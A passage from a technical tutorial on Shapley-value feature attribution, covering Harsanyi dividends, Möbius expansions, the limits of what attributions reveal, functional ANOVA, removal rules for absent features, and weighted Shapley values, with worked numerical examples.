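The frequencies of the drug and the variant change the size of each term, but its members still share it equally. The coefficient of the pair is now 12 − 0.012 − 6 + 0.006 = 5.994, and each feature gets half of it, 2.997. The two features' Shapley values differ because of the single-feature terms, which are 0.006 for the drug and 5.994 for the variant. Learning that a patient has the variant raises the expected score by almost 6 points, because half of all patients take the drug, while learning that the patient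 takes the drug barely changes it.

### Harsanyi's dividends

Harsanyi interpreted the coefficients as dividends and had an economic argument for dividing them equally, which Besner (2022) summarises in *The grand dividends value*. Every player belongs at the same time to all the coalitions that could include that player. Each coalition guarantees its dividend, and a player's share of it is added to the shares from all the other coalitions. If every coalition divides its dividend equally, each player's total is the Shapley value.

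Bargaining theory offers a reason for the members to agree on equal shares. No member of T can obtain any of the dividend c without all the others, so they all get nothing from it if they fail to agree. In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If money is worth the same to every member, this means maximising x_1 × x_2 × … × x_t, where the shares add up to c. Whenever two shares are unequal, replacing both by their average raises the product, so the best division gives c/t to each of the t members. A paper in Harsanyi's collection *Papers in Game Theory* proposes a solution that generalises both Nash's bargaining solution and the Shapley value.

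The argument assumes that the members are in equally strong positions. Suppose two members bargain over a dividend of 12, and one is risk-averse and values an amount x at only √x. Nash's solution then maximises √x × (12 − x), which gives her 4 and the other member 8. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds the same tendency in a different model, where each player chooses how tough to be and more toughness makes the negotiations more likely to collapse. If the n players are identical, each gets 1/n in equilibrium, but a more risk-averse player gets less. Rasmusen also shows that differences in bargaining strength can make the split unequal.

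Myerson (1980), in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, avoids these complications by replacing the negotiations with a requirement that each "conference" of two or more players benefit all its members equally. In the game c·u_T, nobody gains until all the members of T cooperate. If they must then gain equally, each gets c/|T|. This is simpler than a bargaining model, but it assumes equal gains as a principle of fairness instead of deriving them from how the members behave.

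Besner questions a different part of Harsanyi's account, namely how coalitions can operate side by side. In his example, three companies hold patents. Companies 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1 and 4 alone. Companies 1 and 2 are worth 2 together, companies 1 and 3 are worth 6, companies 2 and 3 are worth 9, and all three are worth 18. The Shapley value gives company 3 a payoff of 9. But companies can use their patents in several partnerships at once, so company 3 could make separate deals with the other two. Splitting the surplus equally in each deal would earn it 5 from the first and 6 from the second, for a total of 11. Company 3 would therefore refuse to join a three-way partnership that paid it only 9.

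This difficulty applies to companies but not to a prediction, because no feature can receive the outputs for both {1, 3} and {2, 3} at the same time.

Negative dividends are harder to explain as the result of bargaining. The term −6u_{1,2,3} gives its three members a loss to divide, and people would rather leave with nothing than accept −2 each. Harsanyi's players cannot leave an individual coalition, because he assumes that they belong to all of them. Features don't choose whether to join a coalition, and they don't differ in risk aversion or bargaining strength. Symmetry is therefore the better argument for equal shares in feature attribution. It applies to gains and losses alike and only requires that features with the same effect on v receive the same share.

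## The closed formula and what it leaves out

Every value function is a sum of terms m(T)u_T, and each member of T receives an equal share of its term. By linearity, we can attribute the terms one at a time and add up the results:

φ_i(v) = Σ_{T⊆N} m(T) φ_i(u_T) = Σ_{T∋i} m(T)/|T|

The last sum runs over the sets T that contain feature i, so all other terms, including the constant m(∅), contribute nothing to φ_i. A feature's attribution is therefore its own coefficient plus half of each pair term it belongs to, a third of each triple term, and so on.

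Papers differ on whom to credit for the formula. *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (2020) cites Shapley's 1953 paper, while Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, cites Harsanyi's 1963 paper.

The closed formula also completes the proof that the Shapley value is unique. The null player axiom, symmetry and efficiency fix the attributions for each term, and linearity then fixes them for the sum. At most one rule can therefore satisfy all four axioms, and the average over orders of arrival does. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses three axioms and points out that for any two of them, some other rule satisfies both but not the third. Someone who rejects even one axiom therefore cannot use the uniqueness result to justify choosing the Shapley value.

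The attributions also have the right total. When we add up φ_1 to φ_n, the term m(T)/|T| appears |T| times for each nonempty T, so the total is the sum of all coefficients except m(∅). This sum equals v(N) − v(∅).

Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, starts from marginal contributions instead of axioms. If feature i joins a coalition S, the terms without i cancel, which leaves

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} m(R ∪ {i})

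Feature i therefore receives m(T) only when it is the last member of T to arrive. This happens with probability 1/|T|, so averaging over the orders gives the closed formula again.

### Additive models and models with pairs

If all interaction terms are zero, the formula reduces to the main effect, φ_i = m({i}). Feature i then makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so the averaging weights don't matter. For a linear model whose absent features are averaged over their marginal distributions, the main effect is β_i times the difference between x_i and its mean. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* accepts that the Shapley value matches intuition for additive models, but finds it conceptually limited for others. In one of its examples, each of the d features gets 1/d of the output, regardless of its own value. This happens for the product of d independent features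 with mean zero, because the output averages zero when any feature is absent.

If the model has pair terms but nothing of higher order, then

φ_i = m({i}) + 1/2 × Σ_{j≠i} m({i, j})

If the expansion has no terms larger than pairs, feature i adds m({i}) when it arrives first and m({i}) plus all of its pair terms when it arrives last. Its attribution is the midpoint of the two. This shortcut fails once there are triple terms, because the midpoint gives each member half of a triple term instead of a third. In the running example, feature 1 adds 3 when it arrives first and 1 when it arrives last, but its attribution is 3, while the midpoint is 2.

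### The running example, term by term

With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the small model has four nonzero coefficients besides the constant:

| Set T | m(T) | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 | Share of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Features 1 and 2 each gain 2 from the pair term and lose 2 from the triple term, so their attributions happen to equal their main effects even though both features take part in large interactions.

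Someone who sees only the attributions (3, 1, −2) can't know any of this. The additive model 2 + 3x_1 + x_2 − 2x_3 has the same attributions at the same input and baseline. The two models agree on the output at both ends, but they disagree on four of the eight coalitions:

| Coalition | Original model | Additive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1} | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| {2} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
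| {3} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 0 |

### How many games look the same

The last column of the table is itself a game, and by linearity all its Shapley values are zero. Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference is such a game. Kleinberg and Weiss studied these games in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (1985). Béal, Manea and colleagues, in *Games with Identical Shapley Values* (2018), credit them with observing that every game splits as the one in the table does, into an additive game with the same Shapley values and a remainder whose Shapley values are all zero.

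To find out how many such remainders there are, choose the coefficients of all sets with two or more members freely. Then give each feature the main effect

m({i}) = −Σ m(T)/|T|

where the sum runs over the sets T of two or more features that contain i. Every attribution is now zero. However large and complicated the interactions are, some choice of main effects cancels them completely.

The space of invisible games has dimension 2^n − 1 − n, the number of sets with two or more members. We can also get this number by subtraction, since the games with v(∅) = 0 form a space of dimension 2^n − 1, and the n attributions account for n of these dimensions because they can take any values. With 3 features, 4 of the 7 dimensions are invisible, and with 10 features, 1,013 of the 1,023 are.

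Béal and colleagues describe several sets of building blocks for this space. One set consists of "scapegoat" games, which are worth 1 when exactly one member of a group is missing and 0 otherwise. The members are interchangeable, and the game is worth 0 whether they are all absent or all present, so each member gets zero. The last column of the table is twice the scapegoat game for {1, 2, 3}, plus the games for {1, 3} and {2, 3}, minus the game for {1, 2}.

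### Inferences that fail

#### A zero attribution does not mean that a feature has no influence

The 20-feature parity game showed this, but it also happens with two features. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented admissions model with the score g + d − 2dg. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The model admits applicants with a positive score.

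A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the model rejects her. Suppose gender and department are independent, both average zero, and the removal rule averages over absent features. Each main effect is then 1 and the pair term is −2, so both attributions are 1 − 1 = 0. But a man who applied to the same department would score 2 and be admitted.

In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) give a similar example for the model x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), feature 1 has a main effect of 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. They anticipate the objection that plotting the attributions for many inputs would show that the feature matters. It would for this model, but the value at this one input is still misleading.

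A plot of a feature's attributions does not always show whether the output depends on that feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. Feature 1 has an attribution of 0 at every point of the ring, yet the output clearly depends on it. The removal rule replaces an absent feature without regard to the one that is present, so it also evaluates the model away from the ring. The paper uses a linear program to set the model's values there so that feature 1's attributions are 0 on the ring.

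Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but someone who wanted to hide a feature's influence could aim for one. Hiabu and colleagues cite experiments in which Slack and colleagues hid the importance of protected features by using the model's behaviour away from the data.

#### An attribution does not predict the effect of deleting a feature

Deleting feature i from the full input removes every term that contains it, and it removes the whole term rather than i's share:

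v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = Σ_{T∋i} m(T)

In the running example, the attributions differ from what each feature adds when it arrives last:

| Feature | Attribution | Added to the baseline alone | Added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −6 |

Deleting feature 1 lowers the output by only 1, although its attribution is 3. Deleting feature 3 raises the output by 6, although its attribution is −2.

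Attributions can also mislead readers about which feature matters more. Kumar and colleagues compare the models x_1 + x_2 + x_3 and x_1 + 2x_2x_3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. Each feature gets an attribution of 1 in both models. But in the second model, deleting feature 2 lowers the output by 2, while deleting feature 1 lowers it by 1. A small increase in x_2 also has twice the effect of the same increase in x_1.

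#### The sign does not give the direction of every effect

Feature 2 in the table has a positive attribution, but its presence lowers the output at the actual input. The attribution is positive because it averages the feature's effect over coalitions, most of which don't correspond to that input.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on real data, a small decision tree that predicts from the hour and the light level whether an office is occupied. The tree separates occupied from empty offices almost perfectly on the test data. For one combination of values, hour 10 and light level 320, the coalition values are:

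| Coalition | Predicted probability that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| {hour} | 0.25 |
| {light} | 0.40 |
| {hour, light} | 0.01 |

The light level raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. Its main effect is 0.16 and the pair term is −0.40, so its attribution is 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04. The two effects are large and opposite, but a reader would probably take such a small attribution to mean that light hardly matters here.

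### Cancellation in importance scores

Analysts often rank features by the average absolute value of their attributions over many inputs. This prevents positive attributions at some inputs from cancelling negative ones at others, but terms of opposite sign within each attribution have already cancelled. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each term instead, summing |m(T)|/|T| over the sets T that contain the feature and then averaging over inputs.

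For the single input of the running example, the usual scores are 3, 1 and 2, so feature 2 ranks last. The alternative scores are 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 for feature 1, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for feature 2, and 2 for feature 3, so feature 3 now ranks last. Unlike the usual scores, these add up to 14, which is not the change in the output. They measure how much a feature is involved in the model, which may be what someone wants to know before dropping the feature.

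### Is the loss a flaw?

Under any linear rule that gives one number to each of n features, at least 2^n − 1 − n dimensions of the value function have no effect on the output. The Shapley value attains this minimum. The number of lost dimensions is therefore a weak argument against it, just as averages are useful even though they discard almost everything about the numbers that went into them.

The attributions always add up to the change in output, and they recover an additive model's main effects exactly. One can compute the effect of deleting feature i without an attribution, directly from the two coalition values v(N) and v(N∖{i}).

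This defence works only if readers know what the numbers mean. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that many users do not, and they propose attaching a warning, the Shapley residual, to each attribution. The residual measures how far feature i's marginal contributions are from being the same for every coalition, and it is zero exactly when every interaction term containing i is zero. For x_1 + 2x_2x_3, the residual is zero for feature 1 and nonzero for features 2 and 3. In the office example, it is large for the inputs where light changes direction.

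The residual shows that interactions are present but doesn't list them. The calculation requires every coalition value, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether the warning would help people make better decisions.

#### How much a typical game loses

We can't tell from the size of the invisible space how much of an actual game lies inside it. Fried measured this for all "semivalues", rules that, like Shapley's, weight each marginal contribution only by the size of the coalition. From every semivalue of a game together, we would learn only one number for each feature and order, the sum of the feature's coefficients of that order.

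With four features, for example, suppose {1, 2} and {3, 4} have a coefficient of 1, {1, 3} and {2, 4} have a coefficient of −1, and all other sets have a coefficient of zero. Each feature belongs to one positive and one negative pair, so every semivalue gives every feature zero. For 10 features, all the semivalues together determine 91 independent linear combinations of the 1,023 coefficients of nonempty sets.

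Fried then calculated what share of a game's squared coalition values lies in the detectable part. For standard 10-player examples from economics, such as dividing the cost of an airport runway or voting with unequal weights, the average share was between 0.90 and 1.00. For random games it was 0.089. Fried concludes that the Shapley value's reputation comes from unusually favourable games, and that feature attribution games are unfavourable.

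The part about feature attribution is a conjecture, because Fried did not measure the game of any trained model. A random game gives equal weight to every possible pattern of coalition values, and there is little reason to expect that of a trained model. The result also depends on the measure. If we compare Möbius coefficients instead of coalition values, random games score 0.64, while the unanimity game of four players falls from 0.59 to 0.05. Measuring trained models in the same way would test the criticism better than counting dimensions does.

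Hiabu and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that when features are correlated, a local explanation must specify all the interactions to be meaningful. This is feasible for models that combine only a few features at a time, but a complete list for 10 features can have 1,023 entries, and few people would read it. A less drastic remedy is to report scores for small groups of features as well as for single features.

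## How a model's additive and interaction terms become coefficients

In the running example with the all-zeros baseline, each Möbius coefficient equals the value of a model term at the input (1, 1, 1). For example, the term 3x_1 gives m({1}) = 3, and the term 4x_1x_2 gives m({1, 2}) = 4. Coefficients don't always match terms this way. When they do, we can find a feature's Shapley value by dividing the value of each term that contains it by the number of features in that term, then adding the results.

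Splitting each of a model's terms equally among its features doesn't always give the Shapley values. For the model f = x_1x_2 at the input (3, 5), this split gives each feature 7.5, which is correct for some removal rules but not for others.

### When we can divide a term directly

Suppose a model is a sum of terms, f(x) = Σ g_T(x_T), where g_T uses only the features in T. To find the value of a coalition S, we can apply the removal rule to each term separately and add up the results. This holds for baselines and for both kinds of averaging, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A term whose features are all present keeps its actual value, so

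v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} g_T(x_T) + remainder

where the remainder is whatever is left of the terms with at least one absent feature.

If the remainder is zero for every S, this equation is the expansion of v into unanimity games. There is only one such expansion, so m(T) = g_T(x_T) for every T, and we can divide each written term equally among its features. If the remainder is nonzero for some S, at least one coefficient differs from its written term.

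The remainder is zero if every term is a pure component, meaning that the term is zero in every coalition that lacks any of its features. Such a term equals g_T(x_T) when all of T is present, so its game is g_T(x_T) times u_T.

Given a baseline, a term is pure if it becomes zero whenever any of its features takes its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every model has exactly one decomposition into pure components for that baseline. Their example is a + bx_1² + c sin x_2 + dx_1x_2² with the baseline (0, 0), where every term is already pure. The Shapley value splits the last term equally between the two features, although other rules would split it according to the exponents.

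If we replace sin x_2 with cos x_2, the term is no longer pure, because cos 0 = 1 and removing feature 2 leaves c. The coefficient of {2} is then c(cos x_2 − 1), and the remaining c is added to the constant. The same thing happened in the running example with baseline (0, 0, 1), where the coefficient of {1, 2} was −2 instead of 4 because removing feature 3 leaves −6x_1x_2.

A term that isn't pure can still give equal shares at some inputs. With the baseline (0, 0), the term max(x_1, x_2) at the input (1, 1) is an OR game with coefficients 1, 1 and −1. Its features are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2, half the term's value. But at the input (1, 2), the shares are 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 each.

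### One product under two removal rules

For f = x_1x_2 at (3, 5), here are the coalition values with a baseline of zero and with averaging over independent features that have means of 1 and 2:

| Coalition | Baseline (0, 0) | Averaging, means 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| {1} | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| {2} | 0 × 5 = 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| {1, 2} | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

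With the baseline of zero, the product is pure. The whole 15 is interaction, and each feature gets 7.5.

With averaging, the coefficients are 6 − 2 = 4 for feature 1, 5 − 2 = 3 for feature 2, and 15 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 6 for the pair. Each feature gets half of the pair's coefficient, so the attributions are 4 + 3 = 7 for feature 1 and 3 + 3 = 6 for feature 2. They add up to 13, the change from the average output of 2 to the actual output of 15.

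Part of the product has moved into the main effects because removing feature 2 no longer sets the product to zero. An absent feature 2 has an average value of 2, so raising feature 1 from its mean of 1 to its actual value of 3 adds 2 × 2 = 4 even when feature 2 is absent. We can see all the parts by writing each feature as its mean plus its deviation from the mean:

x_1x_2 = μ_1μ_2 + μ_2(x_1 − μ_1) + μ_1(x_2 − μ_2) + (x_1 − μ_1)(x_2 − μ_2)

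At the input (3, 5), the four parts are 2, 4, 3 and 6. The last three are pure components, because a deviation from the mean averages to zero.

Larger products work the same way. If the features are independent, a product of all the features in T contributes to the coefficient of every subset R of T. The contribution is the product of the deviations from the mean of the features in R and the means of the other features in T. A product of three features with nonzero means therefore produces a constant, three main effects, three pair terms and a triple term. If the modeller subtracts the mean from every feature before multiplying, the product contributes only to the coefficient of T.

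#### The same function written differently

The product x_1x_2 equals (x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 2) + 2x_1 + x_2 − 2, so under any fixed removal rule, both formulas have the same coalition values and therefore the same attributions. But if we split each written product equally between its features and give each single-feature term to its own feature, the results differ. At x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 5, the first formula gives 7.5 to each feature, while the second gives 3 + 6 = 9 to feature 1 and 3 + 5 = 8 to feature 2.

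Both results are Shapley values of some game. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that every way of writing a model as a sum of terms corresponds to a value function, where v(S) is the sum of the terms that use only features in S. The terms are then the coefficients by definition. The two formulas for x_1x_2 describe the same function but lead to different games. Dividing the terms without checking that they are pure therefore lets the choice of formula determine the value function.

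### Averaging over several baselines

According to Herren and colleagues, people who use SHAP commonly compare a prediction with several baselines instead of one. The value of each coalition is then the average of its values for the individual baselines. By linearity, each Möbius coefficient and each attribution is also the average of its values for the individual baselines.

Suppose that feature 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and feature 2 is equally likely to be 0 or 4, independently of feature 1. The means are again 1 and 2, and there are four equally likely baselines. For x_1x_2 at (3, 5), they give:

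| Baseline | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1, 2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| (0, 4) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The averages match the earlier results, although the attribution of feature 2 ranges from 1.5 to 12.5 for individual baselines.

A single baseline at the means, (1, 2), also gives 7 and 6 here, with much less work. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that this shortcut is exact for independent features if the model is multilinear, meaning no term contains a power or other nonlinear function of a feature. For linear models, marginal averaging gives the same result as a baseline at the means even if the features are dependent.

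The shortcut fails for the model x_1² at x_1 = 3. A baseline at the mean of 1 gives an attribution of 9 − 1 = 8, but averaging over the baselines 0 and 2 gives 9 − 2 = 7. It also fails for x_1x_2 if the features are dependent. If we keep only the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 4), the means are still 1 and 2, but the average attributions are now 6 and 5.

### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians had a decomposition of this kind long before anyone used Shapley values to explain models. Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, goes back to work by Hoeffding in 1948. It splits a function of independent features into a constant, main effects and interactions:

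f(x) = Σ f_T(x_T)

where each component f_T averages to zero over any one of its own features.

The functional ANOVA components are pure when the removal rule averages over independent features. If one of a component's features is absent, averaging over that feature first gives zero, and averaging over any other absent features leaves it at zero. The coefficient m(T) is therefore the component f_T evaluated at the input, and the Shapley value divides each component equally among its features. Herren and colleagues confirm this equal division for three features by expanding the Shapley formula.

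If the features are independent, averaging over marginal or conditional distributions gives the same result, because the present features carry no information about the absent ones.

The components are also uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output, which gives the decomposition its name. In the example with four equally likely baselines, the components of x_1x_2 are 2(x_1 − 1), x_2 − 2 and (x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 2). Each has a variance of 4, and the product has a variance of 12.

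Each component thus accounts for a third of the variance, even though the components' values at (3, 5) are 4, 3 and 6. The proportions differ because the variances describe the model over all inputs, while the coefficients describe one prediction. Fumagalli and colleagues note that Owen used the Shapley value in 2014 to summarise the variances of the components. Here, splitting the interaction's variance equally gives each feature 4 + 2 = 6 of the 12.

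### Additive models

A generalized additive model without interactions has the form

f(x) = β_0 + g_1(x_1) + … + g_n(x_n)

where each g_i can be any function of one feature. Under marginal removal, an absent feature i contributes the average of g_i instead of g_i(x_i), so

φ_i = g_i(x_i) − E[g_i(X_i)]

where E denotes the average over the distribution of feature i. We have to subtract the average of g_i, which is generally not the value of g_i at the average input. This is why the attribution for x_1² was 7 and not 8.

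This formula holds even when the features are dependent. Marginal removal ignores how the absent features depend on the present ones, so the change when feature i joins is the same for every coalition. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this. They also trained an additive model on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks based on US census data, and estimated its attributions with Kernel SHAP, a common approximation method. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the curve g_i.

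Under marginal removal, an additive model gives two people with the same value of a feature the same attribution for it. So if a plot shows different attributions at the same feature value, the model must have interactions that involve that feature.

The formula also helps clarify a disagreement about symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model x_1 + x_2, where each feature is either 1 or 2. The probability that x_1 = 2 is p, and the probability that x_2 = 2 is q. At the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. They regard the difference between these attributions as a violation of symmetry, because the two features play the same role in the model and have the same value.

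In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) find the result sensible. The attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and a feature further from its own average contributes more to that difference. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a 2 is normal for feature 1 but unusual for feature 2, so the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. This does not violate the symmetry axiom, because the two features are not interchangeable in the game.

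### Correlated features

Purity is harder to achieve when features are correlated. Hiabu and colleagues' model x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2, with means of zero, variances of one and a correlation of 0.3, shows why. Under marginal removal, the term 2x_1x_2 averages to zero if one feature is absent. If both are absent, however, it averages 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because marginal removal keeps the correlation between absent features. The term is therefore not pure, and the coefficients are:

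| Set | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6 |
| {1} | x_1 − 0.6 |
| {2} | x_2 − 0.6 |
| {1, 2} | 2x_1x_2 + 0.6 |

This explains the main effect of 0.4 at x_1 = 1 in the earlier discussion of this model.

These coefficients are not pure components either, and no other way of writing this model gives components that are all pure. If we remove feature 2, the pair component leaves 0.6 behind and the main effect of feature 2 leaves −0.6. But these cancel, so the remainder is zero and the equal split is still correct.

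Hiabu and colleagues turn this cancellation into a general condition. When we average over any set of features, the components that use at least one of them must add up to zero. Every model has exactly one decomposition that meets this condition, and its components are the Möbius coefficients under marginal removal. Herren and colleagues mention another solution, which is to average over each absent feature separately, as if the features were independent. This removes the correlation, so 2x_1x_2 is pure again.

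#### Using the decomposition

A partial dependence plot already contains a feature's main effect. It shows the average prediction for each value of feature i, with all other features averaged over their marginal distribution. This average is v({i}), so the height of the curve is m(∅) + m({i}).

The full decomposition shows effects that such a plot misses. Hiabu and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals and found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon.

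The decomposition can also be used to remove a protected feature from a trained model. In a simulation, men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, and salaries were one unit per hour plus an extra 20 for men. The trained model predicted a median gap of 29.79 between men and women. Retraining it without the feature for sex left the gap at 29.79, because hours worked still predicted sex. Dropping every component that used sex reduced the gap to 10.57, about what the difference in hours would produce. The decomposition can't determine whether the remaining gap is fair.

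#### A feature that the model ignores

The choice between marginal and conditional removal matters most when one feature can stand in for another. Take the model f = x_1, where feature 2 always equals feature 1 and both have a mean of zero:

| Coalition | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | x_1 | x_1 |
| {2} | x_1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | x_1 | x_1 |

Under conditional removal, the coefficients are x_1 for feature 1, x_1 for feature 2 and −x_1 for the pair. Each feature gets x_1 − x_1/2 = x_1/2, although the model ignores feature 2. Under marginal removal, the only nonzero coefficient is x_1 for feature 1, so feature 1 gets x_1 and feature 2 gets 0.

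The conditional game is an OR game multiplied by x_1. Either feature is enough to know the output, and the negative pair term corrects for counting the same information twice. The model ignores feature 2, but feature 2 changes the game's value when it joins the empty coalition, so it is not a null player and the null player axiom still holds. In a version of this example used by Janzing and colleagues, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and feature 2 has a Shapley value of −1/4 or 1/4.

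Weaker correlations have a similar but smaller effect. If the two features are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the conditional coefficients are x_1, ρx_2 and −ρx_2. With ρ = 0.5 and the input (1, 1), feature 1 gets 0.75 and feature 2 gets 0.25. Conditional removal can produce an interaction term even for a linear model, so Bordt and von Luxburg's result for additive models requires independent features under this rule.

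The example also shows where functional ANOVA stops applying. If the features have a variance of 1, each of the three conditional components also has a variance of 1. These variances add up to 3, but the model's output has a variance of only 1. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Herren and colleagues therefore state that the expansion into Harsanyi dividends is always valid, but that interpreting the dividends as functional ANOVA components requires independent features. They acknowledge that earlier versions did not make this distinction clear. The terminology still varies, since Fumagalli and colleagues use the term functional ANOVA even when the features are dependent.

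### Which removal rule is right?

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined it with conditional averages but approximated these with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that this definition was wrong and that marginal averages are conceptually the right choice. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

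They argue that a model is a computer program whose inputs cause its output, however the features are causally related in the outside world. To find out what an input does, we can set it to a chosen value and leave the other inputs alone. The others then keep their usual joint distribution, which is what marginal removal assumes. In the example, changing x_2 while leaving x_1 alone never changes the output, so feature 2 should get zero.

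The main objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the model on inputs that may never occur. If feature 2 always equals feature 1, combining the actual x_1 with a random value of feature 2 almost always produces an impossible input. Fumagalli and colleagues call this extrapolation and propose conditional averages as the version that fully accounts for how the features are distributed.

Three models show what is at stake. The functions x_1, x_2 and (x_1 + x_2)/2 have the same output for every input that can occur, so no real data could tell them apart:

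| Model | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | x_1 and 0 | x_1/2 and x_1/2 |
| x_2 | 0 and x_1 | x_1/2 and x_1/2 |
| (x_1 + x_2)/2 | x_1/2 and x_1/2 | x_1/2 and x_1/2 |

Marginal attributions depend on which function training happened to produce, while conditional attributions depend only on the predictions for possible inputs. However, conditional attributions can't show which feature the model uses.

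Conditional removal can hide this even when the features are not exact copies. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to simulated data with four features, one of which had no effect on the target. When all the correlations were 0.9, the irrelevant feature had a conditional main effect as large as those of the other three.

Each rule seems reasonable for a different question. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's gender as an input. Conditional removal could give gender a large attribution even if the model ignores it, so marginal removal is the better choice. If the auditor instead wants to know whether gender helps to predict the lender's decisions, conditional removal is more informative, because gender would have a marginal attribution of zero in a model that relies on a close proxy instead of gender itself. Herren and colleagues report that Chen,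 Janizek, Lundberg and Lee took a similar view in 2020, arguing that users have to work out which kind of Shapley value suits their problem.

Both kinds of average still have practical difficulties. Conditional averages require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, because, as Herren and colleagues point out, the joint distribution is almost never known. Marginal averages don't need this estimate, but they use the model's predictions in regions where it may have had no training data.

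*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third option, which accounts for real-world causal relations between the features. The value of a coalition is the average prediction when we actively set its features to their actual values and let the effects spread to the other features. A feature that never contributes to the prediction, directly or indirectly, gets zero.

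For f = x_1 with two identical features, the attributions depend on which feature causes the other. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 also sets feature 1, and each feature gets x_1/2. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 2 has no effect on feature 1, so feature 1 gets x_1 and feature 2 gets 0. Observational data can't distinguish the two cases because the features are equal in both, so the user has to learn the causal direction from another source.

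## Other rules for sharing an interaction term

The equal split of an interaction term follows from the null player axiom, symmetry and efficiency. Any other division must violate one of these axioms, violate linearity, or use information that is not in the value function. Most of the alternatives divide the same Möbius coefficients, so we can compare them by how they divide m(T).

### Fixed weights

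The simplest alternative gives each feature a positive weight w_i and splits every term in proportion to the weights of its members:

φ_i = Σ_{T∋i} m(T) × w_i / w(T)

where w(T) is the total weight of the features in T. These are the weighted Shapley values, which Dehez traces back to Shapley's own work in 1953. With weights 2, 1 and 1, the running example becomes:

| Set T | m(T) | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 | Share of feature 3 |
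|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | −6 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.67 | 0.83 | −1.5 |

The attributions still add up to 2, null players still get nothing, and the rule is still linear. It violates only symmetry: features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the term 4u_{1,2}, but one gets twice as much as the other.

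Doubling feature 1's weight lowered its attribution from 3 to 2.67, because the feature now takes a larger share of the −6 as well as of the 4. If we keep raising the weight, the attribution falls towards 1. Dehez calls this embarrassing for anyone who reads the weights as measures of importance, and he credits Guillermo Owen with noticing it in 1968. Owen suggested reading a weight as slowness to reach a decision. Haeringer instead proposed in 2006 that a larger weight should increase a player's share of positive terms and reduce its share of negative ones.

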